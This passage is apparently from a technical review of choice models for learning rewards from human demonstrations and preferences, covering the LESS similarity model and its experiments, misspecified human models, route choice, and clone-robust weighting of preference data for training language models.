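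The standard fix is to leave ξ out of its own sum when choosing σ, so each trajectory's density comes only from the others. A tiny bandwidth then gives a density close to zero to any trajectory without an exact copy, and a huge one spreads the density too thin, so the best value lies in between. If every trajectory has an exact copy, the objective again grows without limit, so the engineer should remove exact copies first. The self-similarity must stay in D when computing choice probabilities, because a trajectory with no neighbours would otherwise have D = 0.

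The factor in front of the kernel, as printed, is correct for only one feature. With k features it should be 1/(σ√(2π))^k, and using the printed version with several features would make the chosen bandwidth too large. The kernel also applies the same σ to every feature, so a feature measured in centimetres has far more influence than one measured in metres unless the engineer rescales them.

Even the repaired rule doesn't always choose a good bandwidth. For the four paths it selects about 1.15 metres, because only a wide kernel gives the lone left path any density from the others. The probability of going left is then 39 percent, better than 25 percent but well below the 49 percent that LESS could reach.

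The rule measures the spread of the sampled trajectories, but the bandwidth σ should express how far apart two movements must be before people treat them as different options. A researcher could instead estimate σ and the reward together from people's choices. As with the parameter λ of the nested logit, one choice set would not be enough. If people go left 40 percent of the time in the four-path example, almost any bandwidth can explain this with a suitable reward for the left side. To separate the bandwidth from the reward, the researcher would also need choices between the left path and a single right-hand path.

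### Which space to measure similarity in

Bobu and colleagues usually measure similarity between feature vectors, but they point out that one can also compare the trajectories themselves. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) uses a simple measure of this kind to find out which of two demonstrators a participant had imitated. It averages the distance between two paths over all time steps and uses the exponential of minus that average as the similarity, so identical paths have a similarity of 1.

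A measure like this needs no list of features, but it is sensitive to timing. If two people walk along the same straight line at 1 metre per second and one starts 2 seconds later, they are 2 metres apart throughout and their similarity is exp(−2), or 0.14. Someone who walks in step with the first person, half a metre to the side, has a similarity of 0.61 to that person. The engineer would have to align the paths in time before comparing them.

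Raw paths can also be close together when their rewards are very different. Suppose a robot can carry a cup of coffee around a laptop on the left or on the right. A third path, a few centimetres from the right-hand one, takes the cup over the keyboard. No one would choose the third path, but if its similarity to the right-hand path is 0.9, LESS predicts that people will go left 66 percent of the time instead of 50. The useless detour causes the same problem, and the remedy of Duncan and colleagues could be tried here too, weighting each neighbour's similarity by its choice probability relative to that of the path in question.

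Measuring similarity with the features that enter the reward reduces this problem, because trajectories with similar features then have similar rewards unless the feature weights are large. Bobu and colleagues argue that trajectories with the same features are practically equivalent, since these features contain everything relevant to the reward. But in their own opening example, all four paths may have the same features if the reward depends only on a path's length and its distance from the obstacle. Every D is then 4, and LESS predicts that people will go left 25 percent of the time, as the Boltzmann rule does.

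To get 50 percent, the engineer has to include a feature that tells left from right, even though it has no effect on the reward. Bobu and colleagues recognise this and use a path's average horizontal and vertical position as examples of such features. They also warn that if people notice a property that distinguishes every option from all the others, even someone who follows LESS will choose almost as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

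Adding a feature can therefore remove the correction. If the engineer includes the exact duration of each movement, and the three right-hand paths take very different amounts of time, they no longer count as similar. Whether the correction should disappear depends on whether the person sees the paths as three options or one, just as the buyer of a flat may care about the district or about the flat itself.

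LESS's predictions over a continuum also depend on the choice of features. In the earlier example of a walker passing a post, LESS with a small bandwidth and many sampled paths gives the same two predictions as the Boltzmann rule: she goes right 75 percent of the time if the feature is the point where she crosses the line, and 61 percent if it is the angle at which she sets off. If the only feature is which side she passes on, the prediction is 50 percent. LESS improves on the Boltzmann rule because these predictions don't depend on how densely a planning program samples the paths. But they still depend on the features the engineer chooses, because LESS treats equal volumes of feature space as equally available.

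### Inferring a reward from sampled trajectories

For a robot arm, neither D nor the sum over all trajectories has an exact solution, so Bobu and colleagues use a finite sample and a finite list of candidate rewards. In their experiments with a robot arm, the sample contained between 10 and 1,000 trajectories. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Sample a set of trajectories between the start and the goal, and add the demonstrated one if it is missing.
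2. Compute the feature vector of each trajectory, including any features that matter only for similarity.
3. Choose a bandwidth and compute D(ξ) for every trajectory in the set.
4. For each candidate reward, divide the exponential of each trajectory's reward by its D, and rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the probability of the demonstration under that reward.
5. Multiply the prior belief in each candidate by this probability, and rescale the products to add up to one. With several demonstrations, multiply by the probability of each.

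The robot predicts what a person will do next by averaging the choice probabilities over all candidate rewards, weighted by its updated beliefs. Step 3 takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 trajectories, but the comparisons don't involve the reward, so the computer has to make them only once.

The demonstration's D appears in the numerator of its probability and in one term of the sum over all trajectories. In the numerator, it is the same under every candidate reward and cancels in step 5, but in the sum it does not cancel. LESS changes what the robot learns by changing this sum, which determines the expected features. The slope of the log-probability is still the demonstrated features minus the expected features, but the expectation now gives less weight to crowded regions.

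In the earlier example with one path on the left and three on the right, a single demonstration moved the Boltzmann learner's belief in the demonstrated side to 63 percent if it went right and to 81 percent if it went left. With LESS and a similarity of 0.9 between the right-hand paths, these figures become 72 and 74 percent, both close to the 73 percent that a single path on each side would give.

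LESS also makes the result depend less on which paths happen to be sampled. If a random sample has seven paths on one side and three on the other, the Boltzmann rule gives the side with seven an advantage. LESS removes this advantage if the paths on each side count as near-duplicates. However, no reweighting helps if the sample contains no paths on one side.

A sample can also contain movements that the person could not have made, and *I Know What You Meant* (2020) explains that the robot can then learn the wrong reward. For example, someone who can't lift the arm over an obstacle will guide it around the side. If the sample includes paths over the obstacle as options she had, the robot may infer that she wants the arm to stay low. LESS would count those paths as fewer options but would still treat them as options she had rejected.

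LESS gives the probability of a single choice, so using it for rankings requires a further assumption. Suppose a person ranks the four paths by making a fresh LESS choice at each stage, and the three right-hand paths are identical. Once she has ranked a right-hand path first, her next choice is again equally likely to be the left path or one of the remaining right-hand paths. The left path therefore falls between right-hand paths in 37.5 percent of rankings. This would never happen if she simply preferred one side to the other. As in the nested logit, choosing afresh at every stage discards the information her first pick gives about her taste.

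## What the experiments on the LESS model found

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS with people choosing between drawn paths, with simulated demonstrators, and with people guiding a robot arm. Only the study of drawn paths compared the model's predictions with human choices.

### Choosing between drawn paths

A choice model's predictions depend on how much people like each option, which is called the option's reward. Researchers can't fix the rewards through instructions, because someone told to find a short path around an obstacle may also like keeping left. Bobu and colleagues therefore had a control group choose between one path on the left and one on the right, while a test group chose among the same two paths plus two more on the right. They used the odds from the control group's choices to calculate each model's prediction for the test group, so they didn't need to know the rewards themselves.

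The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each only one set of paths. The left and right paths had the same length, colour and number of turns. Another path ran straight through the obstacle as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 3 people who failed it. This left 40 people in the control group and 37 in the test group.

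| | Left path | All right-hand paths |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, one path on the right | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 52.5% |
| Test group, three paths on the right | 41% (15 of 37) | 59% |
| Boltzmann prediction for the test group | 23% | 77% |
| LESS prediction for the test group | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The control group's odds of left against right were 19 to 21, or about 0.90 to 1. With three right-hand paths, the Boltzmann rule predicts 0.90/3.90, or 23 percent, for the left. For LESS, the researchers set the densities by hand to 1 for the left path and 3 for each right-hand path. This treats the three paths as exact copies, so the prediction for the left stays at the control group's 47.5 percent.

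The densities were set by hand, so the study didn't test the kernel, the bandwidth or the choice of features. Merging the right-hand paths into one option gives the same prediction as LESS, and so does a nested logit with λ near zero. The study can therefore provide evidence that people discount similar options, but it can't show that LESS is the right formula for doing so.

In a chi-square test, the observed shares differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (X² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (X² = 0.72, p = 0.4). Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a gap is smaller than a given margin. They had not set a margin beforehand and reported the smallest one that passed, which was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann. These are distances between lists of shares, and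 they correspond to about 16 and 28 percentage points in the share going left. The 16-point margin for LESS is wide, given that the two models' predictions are only 24 points apart.

The fit was worse for the four paths taken separately, because people favoured one of the right-hand paths. The Boltzmann model's predictions still differed significantly from the data (X² = 9.72), while those of LESS did not (X² = 5.76, p = 0.12). These statistics imply that the favourite received 11 or 12 of the 22 right-hand choices. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 11 percent of the time, but Bobu and colleagues suspect that a feature they left out, such as distance from the obstacle, made that path more attractive.

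If so, the predictions need adjusting, because they assume that all three right-hand paths are as good as the one the control group saw. If the favourite was the control group's path, the added paths were worse than assumed, and the Boltzmann rule would predict 31 to 33 percent for the left instead of 23. If the favourite was one of the added paths, the prediction would be between 11 and 25 percent.

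### Allowing for error in both groups

The published test treats the control group's 47.5 percent as exact, although with 40 people its margin of error is about 15 points either way. Working with log-odds lets us allow for error in both groups. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding two equally good paths on the right lowers the log-odds of going left by log 3, or 1.10. The observed drop was

log(19/21) − log(15/22) = 0.28,

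with a standard error of √(1/19 + 1/21 + 1/15 + 1/22) = 0.46. This is 0.82 below the Boltzmann prediction, or about 1.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08), so the study no longer rejects the Boltzmann rule at the usual 5 percent level. For example, if 57 percent of people would really take the left path in a two-way choice, the Boltzmann rule predicts 30 percent for the test group, and sampling error could plausibly explain both observed shares.

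The data still favour LESS, but only modestly. When each model uses the control share that fits it best, the observed choices are about four times as probable under LESS as under the Boltzmann rule. If the true shares were the ones observed here, a similar study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the Boltzmann rule.

An intermediate model fits better than either. A nested logit with the right-hand paths in one group reproduces the observed shares exactly at λ = 0.26 (or 0.24, using the rounded figure of 41 percent). LESS also reproduces them exactly if the similarity between any two right-hand paths is 0.63 instead of 1. But the 95 percent interval for λ covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the sample is too small to show how strongly people discount similar paths.

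Even a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because each person chose only once and people may differ in which side they like. Suppose 47 percent of people favour the left path by 19 to 1, the rest favour the right by 19 to 1, and everyone follows the Boltzmann rule exactly. The left path then gets 47.5 percent of choices in the control group and 42 percent in the test group, almost exactly as observed. As with the dog and cat lovers, strong and opposite tastes can produce the same result as a tendency to discount similar options. The researchers would have needed several choices from each person to tell these explanations apart.

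### Simulated demonstrators

Bobu and colleagues then asked how much the choice of model matters for learning. They simulated people teaching a robot to cross a grid with two objects, where the unknown reward determined whether the robot should stay close to each object or keep away. For each of eight reward functions and 150 random seeds, they drew one set of demonstrations from LESS and another from the Boltzmann rule, for a total of 1,200 sets from each model. A LESS learner and a Boltzmann learner then inferred the reward from every set.

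Each learner did better on demonstrations from its own model. It more often gave the highest probability to the true reward, and it gave that reward more probability on average (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

This result is not evidence of how people choose, because the researchers decided how the simulated people would behave. It is also close to a mathematical certainty, because if the true reward is a random draw from the learner's prior, no learner can identify it more often than one that uses the probabilities that generated the data. Someone could invent an arbitrary choice rule, simulate demonstrations from it and find that a learner using that rule does best. The simulations show what a robot would gain from LESS if people followed it, so the argument for using it on human demonstrations depends on the small study of drawn paths.

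The matching model does better on average, but not for every reward. For at least one of the eight rewards, the Boltzmann learner did better on LESS demonstrations, and for at least one, the LESS learner did better on Boltzmann demonstrations. In the earlier example with two obstacles, the LESS learner split its probability between the true reward and another that also fitted the two demonstrations the Boltzmann learner practically ignored.

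The same pattern appears with other models of choice. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates teachers who judge how a robot moves among pedestrians. Some maximise expected utility, while others follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh risks in a distorted way. The learner that assumed the teacher's own model made better decisions.

### When the robot lacks some of the features

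The robot may not have all the features that people use to judge similarity. In another simulation, Bobu and colleagues let a path's average horizontal and vertical position affect similarity but not the reward. The robot had to infer the reward using only the original features, which didn't include these positions.

The LESS learner still did significantly better than the Boltzmann learner on both measures. However, all the demonstrations in this test came from LESS, so its learner started with nearly the right model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether LESS withstands missing features or merely benefits from this advantage. Testing both learners on Boltzmann demonstrations as well would have helped to separate these explanations.

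### Twelve people and a robot arm

In the robot-arm study, 12 people from a university campus guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug. Their three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from their own body. For each task, the robot's candidate rewards depended on the relevant distance, one of the other two distances, and a measure of efficiency based on speed.

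The researchers didn't know the participants' true rewards, so they couldn't check whether the robot inferred them correctly. Instead, they measured how much its inferences varied with the random sample of trajectories used to represent everything the person might have done. They drew ten samples each of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories and inferred the reward with every sample. For each sample size, they then added up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the ten resulting beliefs. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical.

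When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS was significantly steadier on the laptop task with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories. The difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000, because samples that large represent the possible movements well enough for either model. LESS also did better overall on the table task. On the task of avoiding the person's body, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 trajectories, which doesn't fit the idea that LESS helps most when samples are small. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

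When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was steadier than LESS. On the laptop task, it was steadier with samples of 10, and both learners became very steady as the samples grew. Bobu and colleagues attribute the Boltzmann learner's greater steadiness to over-learning. Some of the 12 demonstrations are likely to lie in sparse regions, and these dominate the Boltzmann learner's conclusion whichever sample it uses.

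Greater confidence can also make a learner steadier. If the robot uses the same sample for all 12 demonstrations, the denominator of the choice formula enters the calculation 12 times, so any sampling error in its logarithm is 12 times as large as with one demonstration, under either model. This error matters more when the learner finds the candidate rewards about equally likely. Suppose it moves the log-odds between two rewards by 1 in either direction. The learner's belief in one of them then varies between 27 and 73 percent if the log-odds average 0, but only between 98.2 and 99.8 percent if they average 5. The Boltzmann learner could therefore have been steadier on the pooled data because it was more confident, whether or not it was right.

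A robot can learn steadily without learning accurately. One that gives 90 percent probability to the wrong reward with every sample gets a perfect steadiness score of zero. Another that gives the true reward 80 percent with one sample and 95 percent with another has a total divergence of 0.23, which counts as worse. Bobu and colleagues say it is unclear whether LESS was less accurate on the pooled demonstrations. It is also unclear whether its advantage on single demonstrations means it was more accurate there.

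### Later work on wrong models of people

No one seems to have published a replication of either study with human participants, or a test of LESS against rival corrections on new human choices. Most related work since 2020 is about other ways a robot's model of a person can be wrong.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compare the error caused by a simulated person's irrationality with the error caused by a robot's mistaken belief that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. The mistaken belief caused far more error. When the robot knew how the person was irrational, the type of irrationality made comparatively little difference to how well it inferred the reward. This supports the search for better choice models, although the experiments concern biases such as short-sightedness rather than the effect of similar options.

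Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that appear in the data.

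They also prove a reassuring result. If the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward weights θ, then the expected squared error in the weights is at most

(2/c) · KL(true behaviour, assumed model),

where c measures the curvature and the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters.

In the earlier example with one path on the left and three copies on the right, people like both sides equally, but the Boltzmann learner's weight on going right is off by 1.10. The divergence between an even split and the Boltzmann prediction at the true weight of 0 is 0.144. The curvature between the true and inferred weights is at least 3/16, so the bound on the error is 1.24. With 30 copies, the error is 3.40 and the bound is 8.2. The theorem therefore applies to near-duplicates, but its guarantee is weak when there are many.

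Hong, Bhatia and Dragan simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their environment worked or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to imitate them. Reward errors shrank as the assumed model approached the imitation policy. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in more of the imitation policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a theory such as LESS would bring the model closer to real behaviour.

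### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had, and LESS can't correct that. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes with simulated people in grid worlds. They generated one set of paths the person considered and another the robot assumed she considered, then compared the robot's behaviour with what it would have done given the right set.

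Typically, the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour enough for it to lose any reward. The worst losses occurred when the person's set and the robot's version of it each contained paths missing from the other, and only the robot's version contained the best path. In extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a path that avoided lava and never reached the goal. When the person crossed some lava on her way to the goal, the robot thought she had rejected the safer path and inferred a badly wrong reward.

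Freedman and colleagues found that a robot whose list left out some of the person's options tended to be overconfident, while one whose list contained extra options tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse in *I Know What You Meant*, but their proof assumes that people always pick the best option, so near-duplicates with slightly lower rewards don't affect the person's choice.

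When people choose with some randomness, the effect of extra options depends on where they lie. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want to go right (a weight of +1) or left (a weight of −1). She goes right, which has a feature value of 1.

| Options the robot lists (feature values) | Belief that she wants to go right |
|---|---|
| Right (1), straight ahead (0) | 73% |
| Right (1), straight ahead (0), left (−1) | 88% |
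| Right (1), a copy of right (1), straight ahead (0) | 67% |

The robot becomes more confident when the list includes an alternative that she seems to have rejected, and less confident when it includes a copy of her choice. LESS would remove the copy's effect and return the robot's belief to 73 percent.

When a person's abilities are unknown, Jonnavittula and Losey assume that the person could only have shown movements similar to or simpler than their demonstrations. Some of these alternatives are noisy versions of the demonstrated movement. In the worst case, a robot that lists too few options learns nothing, while one that lists too many can become certain of the wrong reward. Their method learns by comparing a demonstration with nearby movements, which LESS with a wide bandwidth would treat as near-duplicates of the demonstration, so the two are awkward to combine.

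### Choosing a policy or a strategy before a path

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address a different kind of shared noise. If someone takes the longer of two routes to work four days in a row, the Boltzmann rule still predicts that she will probably take the shorter one on the fifth day, because it draws new noise every time. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that she chooses a whole policy, with probability proportional to

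exp(β · expected total reward of the policy).

Watching her then gives information about her policy and about what she will do next.

This model starts from a distribution over policies that ignores reward, much like the starting weights discussed earlier. In a simplified case, a person repeatedly chooses between two equally good ways around an obstacle. With Laidlaw and Dragan's settings, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a stranger will go right. This rises to 86 percent after she has gone right once and to 95 percent after she has done so four times, while the Boltzmann prediction stays at 50 percent.

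However, the model doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. If one action leads left and three lead right, the same settings predict that a stranger will go left 25 percent of the time, as the Boltzmann rule does. A robot might need both corrections, because the policy distribution links a person's choices over time and LESS links the options within one choice.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. Their policy distribution, which adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes, did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games. It was also more useful for training a robot partner, but the robot was tested with a simulated teammate. Laidlaw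 and Dragan didn't compare their model with LESS, and they used a known reward, leaving unknown rewards to be inferred in future work.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead models a demonstration as two Boltzmann choices, each with its own temperature. The person first picks a strategy (a sequence of steps), then a movement that carries it out. This resembles a nested logit with strategies as the groups. Within each strategy, the prior probabilities of the possible movements add up to one, so listing more versions of the same movement need not make the strategy more likely. If "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" were separate strategies, the model could keep the probability evenly split between them. But it would need a planning program that separates them the way people do.

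### Evidence from route choice

Transport researchers have also moved from lists of complete routes to models of successive decisions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews this work alongside methods for learning rewards. In a recursive logit model, a traveller chooses a road at each junction based on that road's reward and the expected value of continuing from its far end. The model gives a probability for every possible route without listing them all, and under certain assumptions it uses the same recursion as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

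Independent noise at each junction again limits how the model can treat overlapping routes. A nested version relaxes this limit by letting the amount of noise vary across the network. Perturbed utility route choice instead predicts how much traffic will use each road and penalises solutions that put all of it on one route. Routes that share a road also share its traffic, so the model accounts for overlap without needing a bandwidth or a list of routes. Both methods need a known network, which makes them harder to apply to a robot arm moving freely.

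Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible neural network can improve predictions without making clear why people's choices are correlated. They ask modellers to specify a substitution test that would tell their own model apart from one with independent noise. Adding two right-hand paths and seeing who stops going left is a small test of this kind. Such evidence is scarce even in transport research, where Tran and colleagues find few studies of what travellers do after a real change to the network.

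## Weighting training responses by how distinct they are

LESS corrects for similarity among the options a person is choosing from. Someone who compares two responses from a language model doesn't see the rest of the training data, so copies of other responses can't affect her choice. Those copies can still change the learned rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model fits a single reward for each response to all of its comparisons.

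### Rewards follow average win rates

Suppose each response has its own reward, free of any formula, and every pair counts equally. Let P(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, and let Q(x, y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) be the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The pair loss is −Σ P(x, y) log Q(x, y) over all ordered pairs, and its slope with respect to r(x) is Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)], summing over every other response y. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

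Σ P(x, y) = Σ Q(x, y).

The fit therefore matches each response's total wins. If we also count half a win for x against itself on both sides, the right-hand side becomes Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(t − r(y)))) evaluated at t = r(x). This sum is the same increasing function of t for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward.

Ranking candidates by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the ranking result for RLHF. A candidate's average win rate depends on which opponents are in the data, so adding copies of a response can change it.

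Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 75 percent and B to C 90 percent. The table shows what happens as the developer adds copies of C.

| Copies of C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 65.0% | +0.08 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 73.3% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 73.6% | 85.5% | −0.69 |

With one copy of C, A has the highest reward. With two, B overtakes it, because B beats C more often than A does, and comparisons with C now count twice in the fit. These percentages could come from a population in which 50 percent of people rank the responses A > B > C, 10 percent A > C > B, 15 percent B > A > C and 25 percent B > C > A. In that population, the second C puts B ahead even though 60 percent of people rank A first and nobody ranks C first.

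Copying an option does no harm when a Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs exactly, as in Xu and colleagues' examples with two categories. Here the odds of A against B and of B against C multiply to 13.5 to 1, but the odds of A against C are 3 to 1. No set of rewards fits all three, so the fitted rewards depend on how much weight each comparison gets. Asking people about C twice as often would have a similar effect to copying it, if the loss counts every answer.

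Some developers first reduce each pair to its majority winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A would keep its lead in this example, but copies can change the ranking here too. Suppose instead that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each response wins one contest, but adding a second copy of C gives B two wins and puts it first.

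### What robustness to approximate clones requires

Procaccia and colleagues call a learning method robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever the developer adds a new response within ε of an existing one,

- the learned rewards of the new response and the existing one differ by at most δ, and
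- no reward that the method had already assigned changes by more than δ.

Distance here means distance between feature vectors, such as a language model's embeddings of texts. The definition applies only when the observed win rates equal those in the whole population, because a near-copy can supply useful extra comparisons when data is limited. It covers every reward, whereas Tideman's criterion for voting rules covers only who wins.

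Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit fails this test, even with a penalty on large rewards. Their counterexample has three types of people, each following the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| Share of people | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

In this population, 64 percent prefer a to b, 64 percent prefer b to c and 55 percent prefer c to a. Counting half a win for each option against itself, a totals 1.59 wins, b 1.50 and c 1.41. Adding an exact copy of c to the data puts b ahead, with 2.14 wins to a's 2.04.

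### Weights from the nearest region

The correction proposed by Procaccia and colleagues gives each response x a weight w(x) equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. Responses in crowded regions have small weights, and isolated ones have large weights. The weighted fit minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) log Q(x, y) + (κ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

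where κ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The same derivation as before gives

Σ w(y) P(x, y) = κ r(x) + Σ w(y) Q(x, y),

so rewards now follow weighted average win rates. This amounts to letting each response in the data stand in for all the unobserved responses nearest to it.

Their example uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners. They then add a fourth response near the corner (1, 1).

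| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the new response's weight comes from the neighbouring response. Their combined weight is 0.420, up from 0.375 for the neighbouring response alone. If the new response were at (0.99, 1), their combined weight would be 0.380.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person's reward changes only gradually with distance. The proof goes from the old fit to the new one in three steps. It first updates the weights while treating the old response and its clone as one response. It then splits that response into two with identical win rates, which changes no reward. Finally, it gives the clone its own win rates. The first and last steps change the loss only slightly when the clone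 is close, and the penalty ensures that a slight change in the loss moves the rewards only slightly.

The last step has a gap as printed. It uses the smallest weight before the clone is added, but it should use the smallest weight afterwards, which can shrink to zero as the clone gets closer. In the square, for example, the weight of (1, 1) is a quarter of its distance from the clone.

The theorem still holds, because the equation for weighted win rates gives a more direct bound. Suppose the weights stay fixed and the win rates change by at most η. No other response gains on the one whose reward rises most, so that response's predicted win rate can't fall. Its reward can therefore rise by at most η/κ, and the same reasoning limits how far any reward can fall. A similar argument covers the change in weights. The bound weakens as the developer reduces the penalty.

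Robust rewards can still produce a different winner when two responses are nearly tied. For example, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1) and the win rates from the first example, A leads B in weighted win rate by 61.9 to 61.3 percent. With the clone of C at (0.9, 1), B leads by 63.4 to 62.9 percent. A stays ahead if the clone is at (0.99, 1) instead.

A method that gave every response a reward of zero would also pass the stability test perfectly, without learning anything. The case for the weighted fit therefore depends on whether its weights average over opponents sensibly.

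### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on answers to one request, "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then simulated annotators with three sets of tastes.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
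| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

These tastes follow the pattern of the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. For the original dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random for each of 1,000 comparisons. For the dataset with clones, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of food descriptions from about a third to about half.

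The researchers turned each description into an embedding and trained small neural networks to predict rewards from it, averaging the results over 20 runs. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. With the weighted fit, each topic's average reward stayed about the same. The rewards were similarly stable under a second definition of the response space, where romance came first both with and without restaurants.

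The study confirms that the standard fit can change which topic it rewards most, as the theory predicts, but the researchers designed the tastes so that the topics would be nearly tied. The charts show rewards on a scale from about −0.04 to 0.04, and a gap that wide would correspond to a preference of only 52 percent. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to this request might not divide so sharply by topic, and that they don't know how often clones cause trouble in practice. They tested only stability, not whether the weighted rewards led to responses that people liked better.

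### Choosing the space and the embedding

The weights depend on a volume instead of the number of copies, and the developer has to decide what volume to measure. In the example with A, B and C, B gets the higher reward whenever C's share of the weight exceeds 40 percent. Copying C changed the winner because it raised C's share from 33 percent (one of three equally weighted responses) to 50 percent (two of four). With the weighted fit, a developer can cause the same reversal without any copies by drawing the boundaries of the response space so that more of it lies near C.

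For the Paris descriptions, the space was a 1,500-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so no two descriptions can be more than 2 units apart. But a random point in the cube is typically about 11 units from its centre and at least as far from any given description. Nearly all the volume that the method divides up is therefore far from anything the language model wrote. Procaccia and colleagues recognise that many points in the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. Their second space keeps each coordinate within a factor of two of an observed one, which is meant to reduce this problem.

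High dimensions also affect how well the weights discount loose paraphrases. Suppose all the embeddings have the same length and the response space is a ball centred on the origin. The response nearest to a random point is then the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with that point. These inner products behave like correlated normal noise, so the weights equal the choice probabilities of a correlated probit with equal average rewards. The correlation between two responses' noise terms is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

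If two paraphrases have a correlation of 0.75 with each other and are uncorrelated with a third response, the third gets 42 percent of the weight instead of 50. With ten such paraphrases, it gets just under 30 percent, which is much better than the 9 percent it would get if every response counted equally, but the number of paraphrases still affects the result. The theorem guarantees stability only for clones that are close enough, and two real paraphrases may not be.

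The embedding determines which responses are close. A medical answer that recommends 5 milligrams of a drug may have nearly the same embedding as one that recommends 50, although people who know the right dose would rate them very differently. This breaks the theorem's assumption that rewards change gradually, and the two answers would share a weight as though they were interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers who use the method don't have to detect duplicates, but they do have to specify when responses count as close.

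A more detailed embedding can separate such answers, but it can also increase another kind of error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from responses that the embedding fails to distinguish, and the other from pairwise preferences that no single reward can fit, such as cycles. Under mild assumptions, the paper's lower bound on the first part falls as the embedding becomes more detailed, while its lower bound on the second rises. In the paper's experiments, which included preferences for jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

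Copies can also influence the fit through the second part of the error. In one of their examples, people prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one. All three get the same reward, but if the developer adds a copy of the third, the second gets the highest reward. A developer who adopts a more detailed embedding may therefore need weights more, and those weights will depend on the new embedding.

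### Outliers and scarce comparisons

A response far from the others gets a large weight whether it is original or merely bad. Suppose the response space is a line from 0 to 1, with nine sensible responses between 0 and 0.1 and a garbled one at 1. The garbled response is the nearest response to every point above 0.55, so it gets 45 percent of the weight. The rewards of the sensible responses then depend heavily on how often each beats the garbled one, which is little help in finding the best of them. If C were this outlier, its weight would be enough to put B ahead of A. The method protects against someone who floods the data with copies, but adding a single strange response in the right place can still distort the rewards.

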